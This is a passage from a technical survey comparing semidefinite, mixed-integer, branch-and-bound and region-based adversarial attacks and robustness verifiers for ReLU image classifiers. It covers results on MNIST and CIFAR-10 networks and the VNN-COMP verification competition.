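No one appears to have published a replication of the attack or used it on another network. Dutta's thesis, completed in December 2020, is the closest thing to a second report, but it reprints the same table without new attack runs. Dutta names the speed of the SDP as the bottleneck and lists speeding it up as an open question.

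Two of the three researchers worked on a faster solver. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, give an algorithm for a related SDP, which bounds the maximum of a quadratic over a box. The algorithm avoids general-purpose solvers, which they found too slow even for a matrix with 1024 rows, and returns a proof that its bound is valid. They used it to certify networks and did not return to the attack. Their SDP has no counterpart to the slack variables for lowering units, so the algorithm would need some adaptation before it could replace the solver in the 2019 script.

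The most similar work from another group is *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020). Its SDP searches for the perturbed image closest to a chosen target, and the solution can serve as a near-optimal attack even when the relaxation isn't tight. Most other work on SDPs for neural networks focuses on certificates. For example, *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) tests an SDP certificate on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-100, at radii between 0.001 and 0.026.

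## Do other exact and convex searches find what PGD misses?

Awasthi and colleagues compared their SDP attack only with PGD. Several other searches also use more than the local slope. They all rely on the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no hidden unit switches on or off, which makes the best perturbation easy to find once every unit's state is fixed. The searches differ in how they choose those states.

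### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, give the standard version for attacking a network, which they credit to Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. Take a hidden unit with input t, and suppose that t stays between l and u for every perturbation in the box. The unit's output o and a switch s, which must be 0 or 1, obey four constraints:

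o ≥ 0, o ≥ t, o ≤ u · s, o ≤ t − l · (1 − s).

If s is 1, the second and fourth constraints force o to equal t, and the first then requires t to be at least 0. If s is 0, the first and third force o to be 0, and the second requires t to be at most 0. So the constraints describe a ReLU exactly.

In the one-input network, where PGD gets stuck at a margin of −0.1, only two settings of the switches matter. With the first unit on and the second off, the margin is t − 1.3, which has a maximum of −0.1 at z = 1. With the first off and the second on, the margin is −2t − 1.3, which has a maximum of 0.3 at z = −1. The solver compares the two maxima and returns z = −1.

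A network with 1024 hidden units has 2^1024 switch settings, or about 10^308, too many for a solver to try. The solver doesn't need a switch for any unit whose bounds l and u have the same sign, because that unit never changes state. It fixes the other switches a few at a time and lets the rest take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear relaxation. If the maximum of this relaxation is negative, no adversarial example exists under any setting that agrees with the switches fixed so far, so the solver discards all those settings at once.

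This can settle images that the SDP leaves undecided. The earlier two-input network, with margin |z₁ + z₂| + |z₁ − z₂| − 2.4 and a radius of 1, has a true maximum of −0.4, but its SDP maximum is 0.43, so the SDP can't prove that the image is safe. The linear relaxation is even looser, with a maximum of 1.6. Fixing the sign of z₁ + z₂ leaves that maximum unchanged. Fixing the sign of z₁ − z₂ as well leaves no unit to relax, and the maximum drops to −0.4 in all four cases. Solving four easy linear programs therefore proves that the image is safe.

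For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the samples and proved that the others had none. PGD, or any other attack, could therefore have missed adversarial examples for at most 4.38% of the samples, even if it had failed on every one.

The drawback is that running time can grow exponentially with the number of units that may switch. According to Zhang and colleagues, a MIP solver can take hours even on a small network, unless training has made the network easy to verify.

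### Branch and bound with a head start from PGD

A general-purpose MIP solver doesn't use the network's layered structure or PGD's near misses, and it runs mostly on ordinary processors instead of graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues wrote BaB-Attack to fix these three limitations. BaB stands for branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into cases and uses bounds to discard the hopeless ones.

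This can work well on the 20-pixel network, where PGD almost never reaches the one corner with a positive margin. The search first splits on one pixel's hidden units. In the branch where they restrict the pixel to values above −0.2, the pixel can contribute at most 1.2 instead of 1.6, so the upper bound on the margin falls from 0.2 to −0.2 and the search can discard the branch. Repeating this for each pixel in turn leads to the positive-margin corner after 20 splits.

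Real networks have looser bounds, so many branches survive and the search has to choose between them. BaB-Attack works roughly like this:

1. Run PGD from many starting points, and collect the perturbed images that came closest to fooling the network.
2. Split on eight hidden units at a time, which turns each branch into 256. For each new branch, compute an upper bound on the attack margin with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that passes bounds through the network layer by layer on a graphics card.
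3. Discard the branches with a negative bound. Draw a random sample from the others, favouring those with the highest bounds, and split again.
4. In the most promising branches, fix every unit that has the same state in all the collected near misses, and give the remaining problem to a MIP solver.
5. Meanwhile, work upwards from individual near misses. Keep most units in the state they have there, free those on which the near misses disagree, and let a MIP solver look for something better.

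Step 5 addresses the situation in which PGD gets stuck. A PGD run on the 20-pixel network typically ends with about 12 pixels at the wrong end. A MIP solver that frees one pixel's units can move that pixel to the other end, even though the margin dips on the way. Zhang and colleagues report that restarting PGD from the near misses didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

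They tested this on images where cheaper attacks had failed, and those attacks were unusually thorough. Two versions of PGD each ran for 1,000 steps from 500 starting points, and AutoAttack ran as well. The verifier then removed every image that it could certify. The remaining images went to BaB-Attack and to a MIP solver, with a limit of one hour per image:

| Network and radius | Broken by the cheaper attacks | Certified | Undecided | Broken by MIP | Broken by BaB-Attack |
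|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B, 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 E, 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F, 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

All the networks are convolutional. Judging by their layer sizes, A has about 1,300 hidden units and B about 4,800. On A, the average running time was 36 seconds for BaB-Attack and 66 seconds for the MIP solver. On B, the averages were 167 seconds and 2,210 seconds. (They leave out the images on which a method ran out of time.)

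Exact methods find a few adversarial examples that very heavy gradient attacks miss. On network A, 8,218 images survived the less compute-intensive attacks, and the verifier certified all but 47 of them, so no search could break more than 0.6% of the 8,218. The SDP attack's rate at the same radius is 30%, but it was measured against PGD runs of unreported length and on a much weaker network than A, which classifies 98% of unperturbed digits correctly.

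Network B's robust accuracy is less certain. BaB-Attack broke 32 of the 616 undecided images, and the other 584 are still undecided, so the robust accuracy could be anything from 67.5% to 73.3%.

To see which components of BaB-Attack mattered most, Zhang and colleagues turned them on one after another. On network B, the harder of the two, the attack succeeded on 4 images when it chose branches at random and on 6 when it chose them by their bounds. Fixing the units on which the near misses (points where gradient attacks had nearly succeeded) agree raised this to 10. Most of the gain came from the upward search, which uses an exact solver to search around the near misses. Adding it to the bound-guided version raised the count from 6 to 31, and all the components together reached 32. The bounds mattered more on network A, where they raised the count from 8 to 16 out of the eventual 20.

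Simpler methods could also break some of these images. With 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, Square Attack broke 4 of the 47 undecided images on network A but only 3 of the 616 on network B.

How much a stronger attack can add depends heavily on how the network was trained. Zhang and colleagues also tested two CIFAR-10 networks from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, whose training included a certified defence. The verifier and the attacks that need less computation left no images undecided for one network and one image undecided for the other, so a stronger attack could have resolved at most one more image.

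### One linear region at a time

Mixed-integer solvers and BaB-Attack both fix some units and reason about the rest. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) fix all the units at once. Each on/off pattern corresponds to a linear region, a part of the input space with flat sides in which the network is linear. Within one region, the search for the shortest perturbation is

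minimise the length of z, where a · z + b ≥ 0 and every hidden unit keeps its state.

Here a · z + b is the attack margin in that region, and each hidden unit adds one linear constraint. The problem is a convex quadratic program with Euclidean length and would be a linear program with the per-pixel measure. In the one-input network, the region around the original image contains no adversarial example. In the region to its left, the margin is −2t − 1.3, which reaches zero at z = −0.85, so the shortest perturbation has length 0.85.

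After solving one region, Croce and Hein draw random points around the best perturbations found so far and solve the region that each point falls in. Moving to a neighbouring region fails because the solution usually lies where many of the flat sides meet, and the number of neighbouring regions there grows exponentially. With their settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

They compared it with a MIP solver on two tiny MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. On all 50 test images, the attack found a perturbation as short as the provably shortest one. It took about 2 seconds per image on one network and less than half a second on the other. Their own MIP program took over 1,000 seconds, though they say it may not have been efficient. The best established attack on each network found perturbations 2% to 3% longer on average and 35% to 45% longer in the worst case.

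The result doesn't carry over fully to larger networks. Croce and Hein also attacked an adversarially trained network with a single hidden layer of 1024 units, the same size as the one Awasthi and colleagues attacked. The region attack found a shorter perturbation than the Carlini-Wagner attack on 83% of 1,000 images, but on one of the others the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was less than half as long. Croce and Hein reran their attack on the 79 images where it had done clearly worse. After seven runs it had overtaken the Carlini-Wagner attack on 24 of them and was still improving, so the first run had not reached the optimum.

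### Where PGD was wrong by 50 points

A year later, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) introduced a solver for graphics cards that is about a thousand times faster. In a large network, a region has too many constraints to store, but the solver only needs to multiply them by a vector, which it can do by running the network forwards or backwards. The solver also works on the dual problem, whose value never exceeds the length of the shortest perturbation in the region. It can therefore abandon a region as soon as that value exceeds the length of the shortest perturbation found so far.

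One of their targets was the adversarially trained MNIST network from the public challenge described in the previous section. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length, on the first 500 test images:

| Euclidean radius | Accuracy left by one PGD run | By PGD with 10,000 restarts | By the region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
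| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

At a radius of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts fails to break more than half of the images, but the network withstands attack on at most 3.2%. The region attack must have broken at least 94% of the images that PGD couldn't, far more than the SDP attack's 30%.

But this network was trained with per-pixel perturbations, and the per-pixel and Euclidean measures allow very different changes. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a Euclidean length of 8.4. A Euclidean radius of 2.0 rules that out but lets an attacker turn four pixels from black to white. On the same network with the per-pixel measure, the best attack on the public leaderboard beat PGD with 50 restarts by less than 2 points. PGD can therefore miss almost nothing or almost everything on the same network, depending on how the perturbation is measured.

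When Croce and colleagues trained a network of the same design against Euclidean perturbations, the region attack lost its advantage over PGD. At a radius of 2.5, PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.6%, while the region attack reduced it only to 41.6%.

PGD also overestimated robustness on the CIFAR-10 networks, by up to 20 percentage points. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which also follows gradients, was never more than 1.8 points behind the best result on these networks, so a better gradient attack would have been enough to correct the estimates. On one network at a radius of 1.25, for example, PGD left 30.2% accuracy, the region attack 12.4% and Carlini-Wagner 11.4%. On the MNIST network above, however, Carlini-Wagner left 64.4% accuracy at a radius of 2.0, so no gradient attack in the test came close to the best result.

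The largest network they attacked has 2.9 million units. On 100 images, the region attack was at most 3 points stronger than PGD with 1,000 restarts, and at some radii it was a point weaker. The attack searched a few thousand regions, which are a tiny sample of the activation patterns in a network of that size.

This comparison was reasonably fair in computing time, unlike the comparison between PGD and the SDP attack. For 500 images on a CIFAR-10 network with about 375,000 units, the region attack took 150 hours on one graphics card, or 18 minutes per image. PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for each radius, or about 90 hours for the five radii that one run of the region attack covers.

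### What verification competitions add

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared programs that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, and a tool must either prove that the property holds for all those inputs or give one that violates it. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, the verifier behind BaB-Attack, won. It now includes that attack, according to Zhang in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*.

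Some of the problems are well suited to finding out what PGD misses. One set has 200 problems with small vision transformers and CIFAR-10 images. Its organisers first ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and removed every image on which it succeeded, so any counterexample that a tool finds there is one that this PGD run missed. Other problems come from SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples.

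Another set consists of networks built from 3-SAT formulas. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU units. Part of the hidden layer evaluates the formula, and the rest checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A violating input exists only if the formula has a solution. The set contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the right answer is known for every network. The construction also shows why no fast search can work for every network with one hidden layer, because such a search would solve 3-SAT quickly.

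The final scores don't show how many counterexamples only the verifiers found, because they combine the ten points a tool earns for each proof with the ten it earns for each valid counterexample. But anyone can count them in the organisers' published results by comparing the other tools with SuperSimple. This deliberately basic entrant runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with simple bounds, without branching, so its PGD run missed any valid counterexample that only other tools found.

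Even this count would overstate what the exact methods find, because many verifiers get their counterexamples from ordinary attacks. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) looks for counterexamples by running a gradient attack repeatedly with different settings, and uses branching to find proofs. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) is closer to the idea behind the SDP attack. It takes the input at which the relaxed problem reaches its bound and tests the real network on it. This is a kind of rounding without noise, and it adds almost no computation because the verifier has to compute the bound anyway.

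The competition also had to decide what counts as a counterexample very close to the decision boundary. In earlier years, an input could violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so a tool could find a counterexample to a problem that had no real one, and two tools with opposite answers could both be right. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the network's output misses the target by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer doesn't count as evidence against a tool that called the problem safe. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases are still difficult, because computers round numbers and two programs can classify the same image differently. This rounding also limits the precision of "exact" solvers.

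They also show that complete verification is still far from routine use. On six convolutional networks trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN worked on 60,000 problems for up to 1,000 seconds each and ran out of time on 2,994 (5%). The worst result was on a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, where it left 14.3% of problems undecided.

### Set against the SDP attack

| Search | Largest network in these tests | Time per image | Can it prove an image safe? |
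|---|---|---|---|
| SDP attack (Awasthi and colleagues) | 1,024 hidden units in one layer | 200 seconds per wrong class | only if the SDP maximum over the full box is negative |
| MIP (Zhang and colleagues) | about 6,200 units with undecided images | 66 to 2,210 seconds on MNIST | yes, given enough time |
| BaB-Attack (Zhang and colleagues) | about 6,200 units with undecided images | 36 to 167 seconds on MNIST | in principle, but not as they ran it |
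| Region attack (Croce and colleagues) | 2.9 million units | 18 minutes with 375,000 units | no |

The times come from different machines, and BaB-Attack had the advantage of a graphics card. Even so, the SDP attack is not clearly better in any column. It handles the smallest network, takes at least as long as BaB-Attack, and can rarely prove anything. Branch and bound is also more flexible. It works for any kind of network for which one can compute bounds, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out, whereas the 2019 SDP covers only ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

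None of this shows that the SDP attack finds fewer adversarial examples than the other attacks, because nobody seems to have compared it with any of them on the same network. Zhang and colleagues tested six further attacks on their undecided images, but not the SDP attack, which would first have needed an extension to deeper networks. The region attack has no published results with the per-pixel measure, although Croce and Hein note that it would only need linear programs. Running both attacks on Croce and Hein's MNIST networks with a single layer of 1024 units would show whether the SDP attack finds smaller perturbations or just different ones.

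The most informative missing experiment would run a MIP solver or BaB-Attack on the network from 2019. That network is about the same size as network A, which took the MIP solver about a minute, but it would probably be much harder to solve. Each first-layer unit in network A is connected to only 25 pixels. If its weights have an average size of 0.05, a perturbation of radius 0.3 can shift its input by at most 0.4. That is too little to switch many of the units on or off, so the solver can ignore those switches. Each first-layer unit in the 2019 network is connected to all 784 pixels, so with weights of the same size its input can shift by almost 12. Nearly all of the 1024 units could then switch, and the solver would have to account for each of them.

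## When is the relaxation exact, and can it handle larger networks?

The attack needs a rounding step only because the SDP's vectors can leave the line through u₀. If they all stay on it, the solution matrix has rank one, and an attacker can read the change in each pixel from its first row. No other perturbation in the box has a larger margin. This happened in the original one-input network, where the SDP returned z = −1.

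The SDP maximum can also be correct when the first row of the solution matrix doesn't give an attack. Suppose the margin is |z| − 0.5 and the radius is 1, so z = 1 and z = −1 both reach the true maximum of 0.5. The SDP maximises the length of a vector u, and every u of length 1 also reaches 0.5. Interior-point methods, the standard SDP solvers, converge to a solution of the highest possible rank, which here has u perpendicular to u₀. The first row then gives z = 0, which is the unperturbed image.

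For this reason Richard Zhang, in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, calls a relaxation tight only if it has a rank-one solution and no other. "Exact" has that stricter meaning below. (BaB-Attack is the work of a different Zhang.)

### The hyperbola test

Richard Zhang analyses an attack that is easier to study than the search in the box. The attacker picks a target for the last hidden layer's outputs, then looks for the input closest to the original in Euclidean distance that brings those outputs within ρ of the target. The usual condition, a positive margin, is a limiting case because it confines the hidden outputs to one side of a flat boundary, and the surface of a ball of radius ρ becomes nearly flat as ρ grows.

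With a single hidden unit, the problem is

minimise |x − x̂|, where |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ.

Take an original input x̂ = −1 and a target ẑ = 1. If ρ is 0.4, the output has to be at least 0.6, so the closest input is 0.6, at a distance of 1.6. If ρ is 0.8, the closest input is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2.

In the SDP, x becomes a vector. The SDP allows vectors outside a bowl-shaped curve, which is one branch of a hyperbola. The tip of the bowl lies on the line through u₀ at ẑ − ρ, which is the true answer. The original input lies on the same line, inside the bowl, and the SDP finds the shortest path from it to the outside. The relaxation is exact if and only if that path goes through the tip.

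Whether the relaxation is exact depends on how sharply the bowl curves at its tip. The circle that best fits the tip has a radius of ẑ²/ρ − ρ. If the original input is closer to the tip than this radius, the tip is the nearest point and the relaxation is exact. Otherwise, a point on a side wall is nearer. For ρ = 0.4, the radius is 2.1 and the tip is 1.6 away, so the relaxation is exact. For ρ = 0.8, the radius is only 0.45 and the tip is 1.2 away, so the nearest point is on a side wall and the SDP reports a distance of 1.04 instead of 1.2. With these values of x̂ and ẑ, the relaxation is loose for ρ between 0.5 and 1. For ρ of 1 or more, the original input already meets the condition, so the distance is zero.

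Zhang extends this to a whole hidden layer and proves that the relaxation is exact if ρ is small enough and the original input is not too far from the target. But ρ must be less than a quarter of the smallest target output, so every hidden unit has to be on at any input that reaches the target. The layer is then linear, and an ordinary convex program would find the same perturbation. The theorem also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, which is impossible if the layer has more units than inputs, as in the network that Awasthi and colleagues attacked.

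The experiments are better evidence of when the relaxation is exact. For 1,000 pairs of MNIST images, Zhang used the hidden outputs of one image as the target for the other. On a convolutional network, the SDP had a rank-one solution in every case when the target was in the first layer, but the solver never found one when the target was in a later layer.

For the actual attack problem, where the goal is a positive margin, the relaxation is generally loose even with one hidden layer, but a loose solution can still be useful. Zhang approximated the margin condition with balls of different sizes, using a network with one layer of 50 units and images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The SDP was loose for ρ between 0.4 and 60, but keeping only the component of each pixel's vector along u₀, without adding noise, still gave an input that fooled the network throughout that range.

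### Why a second hidden layer loosens the bound

Applying a second ReLU to the output of the first doesn't change the network's output, since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), so the true distance for ρ = 0.4 is still 1.6. But the SDP now has an extra vector, and its answer drops to 1.43.

With one layer, the vector for the hidden output has to lie in a ball around the target. The shortest vector in that ball is on the line, and turning away from the line lengthens the vector quickly. With two layers, the ball constrains only the second hidden vector. The first has to lie outside a bowl like the one above, where turning adds less length. In this example, the SDP's distance is the length of the first hidden vector plus the cosine of its angle to u₀. On the line, this is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. If the vector turns by 59 degrees, its length grows to 0.92 but the cosine falls to 0.52, which reduces the distance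 to 1.44.

The SDP here has no bounds on the hidden units' outputs. Adding them makes a large difference in practice but does not restore exactness.

### An SDP for deeper networks

The 2019 SDP covers a single hidden layer, but the image-dependent SDP that Raghunathan and colleagues published in 2018 works for any number. It describes each unit by the constraints from before, o ≥ 0, o ≥ t and o · (o − t) = 0, which make the output o the larger of 0 and the input t. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the same constraints can be used in every layer. Each constraint involves at most a product of two variables, so one large matrix, with a row for every pixel and every hidden unit, can hold them all. The SDP also includes o² ≤ (l + u) · o − l · u, where l and u are lower and upper limits on a unit's output, to stop the unit's vector from growing too long. Without this constraint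 on the hidden layers, the SDP failed to certify more than 90% of images.

The usual alternative at the time was a linear program (LP), which bounds each ReLU from above by the straight line between its two extreme values. For a single unit, this is at least as good as the SDP. The SDP wins when units share inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and maximise

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum is 2. The LP gives 3, because it lets both units output more than they can at the same time. The SDP gives 2.41, because the two units' input vectors can't both reach full length, as in the earlier two-input network. In networks with random weights of +1 and −1, the gap widens with size. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that quadrupling both the number of inputs and the number of hidden units increases the LP bound about 16-fold, but increases their limit on the SDP bound only 8-fold.

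The SDP and LP relaxations were tested on an adversarially trained MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, at a radius of 0.1. PGD fooled the network on 9% of 1,000 images. The SDP certified all but 18% of the images, and the LP certified none. Each SDP took about 25 minutes to solve on a four-core processor, while each LP took 5. In 2018 these were the first useful certificates for an adversarially trained network of this size, although later methods have surpassed them.

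The images that the SDP could not certify would be good targets for a stronger attack. After PGD, the correct class still led by an average of 1.2 on these images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones. Raghunathan and colleagues used only the bound, but the solver also returned the full matrix, so the rounding from the 2019 attack would apply unchanged to its pixel rows.

### Replacing the matrix with an eigenvalue

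An interior-point solver can't solve this SDP for much larger networks. Its memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of units and its running time with the sixth, so doubling the number of units multiplies memory by 16 and running time by 64. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that the solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for 10,000 units.

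Their own method never stores the matrix. It works on the dual problem, which attaches a nonnegative multiplier to every constraint, and adds each constraint's slack times its multiplier to the margin. A real input satisfies all the constraints, so these terms can't lower its value. The maximum of the new function is therefore an upper bound on the margin for any such multipliers. The new function is quadratic, so the largest eigenvalue of its coefficient matrix limits how large it can get.

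The two-variable problem from the first section, g(a, b) = −a − b − ab, shows the last step. Its coefficients form this matrix:

```
 0   −1   −1
−1    0   −1
−1   −1    0
```

Multiplying the matrix by the vector (1, a, b) on both sides gives 2g. This can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, 1, times the vector's squared length, which is at most 3. So g is at most 3/2, which equals the SDP maximum from before, and this derivation doesn't need the vectors at 120 degrees.

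For a network, the algorithm adjusts the multipliers step by step to lower the bound. Each step needs the eigenvector for the extreme eigenvalue. The algorithm can approximate this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards. Memory use then grows only in proportion to the number of units. The bound is valid at every step, provided the eigenvalue is exact, so the algorithm can stop early. On a large convolutional network, approximating the eigenvector took 0.2 seconds and an exact calculation took 5 minutes, so Dathathri and colleagues did the exact calculation only for the final bound.

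| Convolutional network | Radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by LP | Certified by SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 units | 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 units | 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 units | 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

None of these networks was trained to make certification easier. The certified share rose from less than 1% to 88% on MNIST, and from 6% to 40% on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. Solving one SDP took up to 3 hours on a graphics card, or up to 15 minutes for fully connected networks with about 1,000 units.

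The table also gives upper limits on how often another attack could succeed where PGD failed. On the MNIST network, at most 8% of the images that survived PGD can have an adversarial example within the radius. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the limits are 25% and 49%. The 49% limit reflects the looseness of the relaxation more than any weakness in PGD, since Dathathri and colleagues found that their bounds get looser as networks grow.

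### From a dual bound back to an image

In the toy problem, the dual method ends with the number 3/2 and the eigenvalue 1, but an attacker also needs values for a and b. Rescaling the eigenvector so that its first entry is 1 and reading the other two entries as a and b is unreliable, because every nonzero vector whose entries add up to zero is an eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1, and the algorithm may return any of them. The vector (1, −1, 0) gives a = −1 and b = 0, where g reaches its true maximum of 1, but (2, −1, −1) gives a = b = −1/2, where g is only 0.75. The vector (0, 1, −1) gives no values for a and b, because its first entry is 0 and can't be rescaled to 1.

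Rounding requires the SDP's solution matrix, or at least its rows for u₀ and the pixels. At the optimum, this matrix is a combination of the eigenvectors that tie for the extreme eigenvalue. An attacker could therefore collect these eigenvectors and look for the combination that satisfies the SDP's constraints. In the toy problem, each of the three vectors must have length 1, and only the 120-degree matrix meets this condition. The attacker could then use the usual noise to get values for a and b.

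On a real network the algorithm stops short of the optimum, so both the ties and the matrix would be approximate. That would invalidate a certificate but not an attack, since an attack's images are tested on the network anyway. Dathathri and colleagues also mention solvers that build the solution from rank-one pieces and store only a compressed sketch of it, again in memory proportional to the network's size. They didn't use one, and all the perturbations in their experiments came from PGD.

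### Keeping the vectors short

A cheaper way of keeping the solution is to store the vectors themselves and limit their length. A table for n vectors has about n²/2 distinct entries, but if every vector has only r coordinates, nr numbers describe them all. For the network from 2019, with 1809 vectors and r = 10, that is about 18,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million. Any table of inner products automatically has no negative eigenvalues, so that constraint disappears as well. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, apply this to the SDP for deeper networks. (This is Richard Zhang again.)

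The drawback is that the problem is no longer convex. When r = 1, the vectors are just numbers, and the problem is the original search for a perturbation, with all its local maxima. Each extra coordinate gives the search more directions to move in. Two coordinates in total are enough for the rotation that took the SDP past the point where PGD got stuck in the one-input network.

The algorithm starts with r = 2 and goes like this:

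1. Run PGD, and use its result as the starting point for the first coordinate. Fill the remaining coordinates with small random numbers.
2. Let a standard local solver improve the vectors until it can go no further.
3. Use the multipliers that the solver also returns to compute a dual bound, as in the eigenvalue method. If this bound matches the value of the solution, the solution is the best possible for the SDP.
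4. If it doesn't, add one coordinate to every vector. The eigenvector from the failed check supplies a direction in which the solution can improve. Go back to step 2.

In theory r may have to grow to the order of √n, but in the experiments r = 10 was always enough. Chiu and Zhang tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, on the first 1,000 images that it classified correctly. The version below includes bounds on the hidden units, and the times are averages per image on a laptop.

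| Radius | Survive PGD | Certified by low-rank SDP | Certified by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 per pixel | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 791 (2 s) |
| 0.15 per pixel | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 535 (22 s) |
| 1.0 Euclidean | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) |
| 1.5 Euclidean | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) |

The SDP is clearly better for Euclidean perturbations. For the per-pixel perturbations of the 2019 attack, branch and bound did as well or better on this network in a fraction of the time. (On a normally trained network, the SDP certified slightly more images than α,β-CROWN at all three per-pixel radii, but it was again slower.)

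This method would be the easiest of those here to turn into an attack. The first coordinate of each pixel's vector is its component along u₀, and the others are the perpendicular part. These are the two inputs to the rounding formula from 2019, and the attacker wouldn't have to factor a matrix. With r = 10, each random draw would take nine Gaussian numbers. The attack would also work on networks with several hidden layers. But Chiu and Zhang report only certificates, so it is unknown how often the rounded images would succeed where the PGD run in step 1 had failed.

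### One extra number per layer

Bound propagation, the method inside α,β-CROWN, avoids the semidefinite matrix by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it from above or below. It then works back through the layers to get a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the correct class's lead. If the minimum of that function is positive, the image is safe.

Bound propagation works well for a box but badly for a Euclidean ball, because it first encloses the ball in a box to choose its linear bounds. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slopes of the linear bound and improves its constant term, using a formula with one adjustable number per layer. The formula comes from solving the dual of a small SDP by hand. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a ball of radius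 1, ordinary bound propagation gives the lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1. The new formula raises the constant from −1 to about −0.71, the highest valid value for those slopes.

SDP-CROWN can handle much larger networks than any other SDP-based method discussed here. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, at a Euclidean radius of 8/255, it certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image. PGD found no adversarial example for 72.5%, and the same bound propagation without the new formula certified only 2.5%. On a small MNIST network at a radius of 1.0, SDP-CROWN certified only 32.5%, while the low-rank SDP certified 53% and PGD found no adversarial example for 54%. The low-rank SDP took 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues trained all these networks to keep their scores from changing quickly as the input changes, which makes any network easier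 to certify.

The method is of very little use to an attacker. Its final linear function has its minimum at one point of the ball, and testing the network on that point takes almost no compute. But the method doesn't produce the vectors needed to generate noise that is correlated across pixels. Its improvement also applies to Euclidean balls, not to the per-pixel box used in the 2019 attack.

### When the solver itself fails

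Depth also causes problems for the solver. An interior-point method moves through matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that for deep networks, the relaxation may contain no such matrix. If even one hidden unit stays off for every allowed perturbation, its vector has length zero, which puts a zero on the matrix's diagonal and forces one of the eigenvalues to be zero. A unit with very small weights has almost the same effect. Verifiers remove the units they can prove are off, but quick bounds miss some of them.

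Ueda and colleagues measured how large the smallest eigenvalue could possibly be in networks with 20 units per layer. On tiny MNIST images it fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, and with ten layers they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They then tried five remedies on full-size images. The most successful one simply drops the bounds on the hidden units' outputs:

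| Layers | SDP from 2018 solved | Solved without hidden bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 66% |

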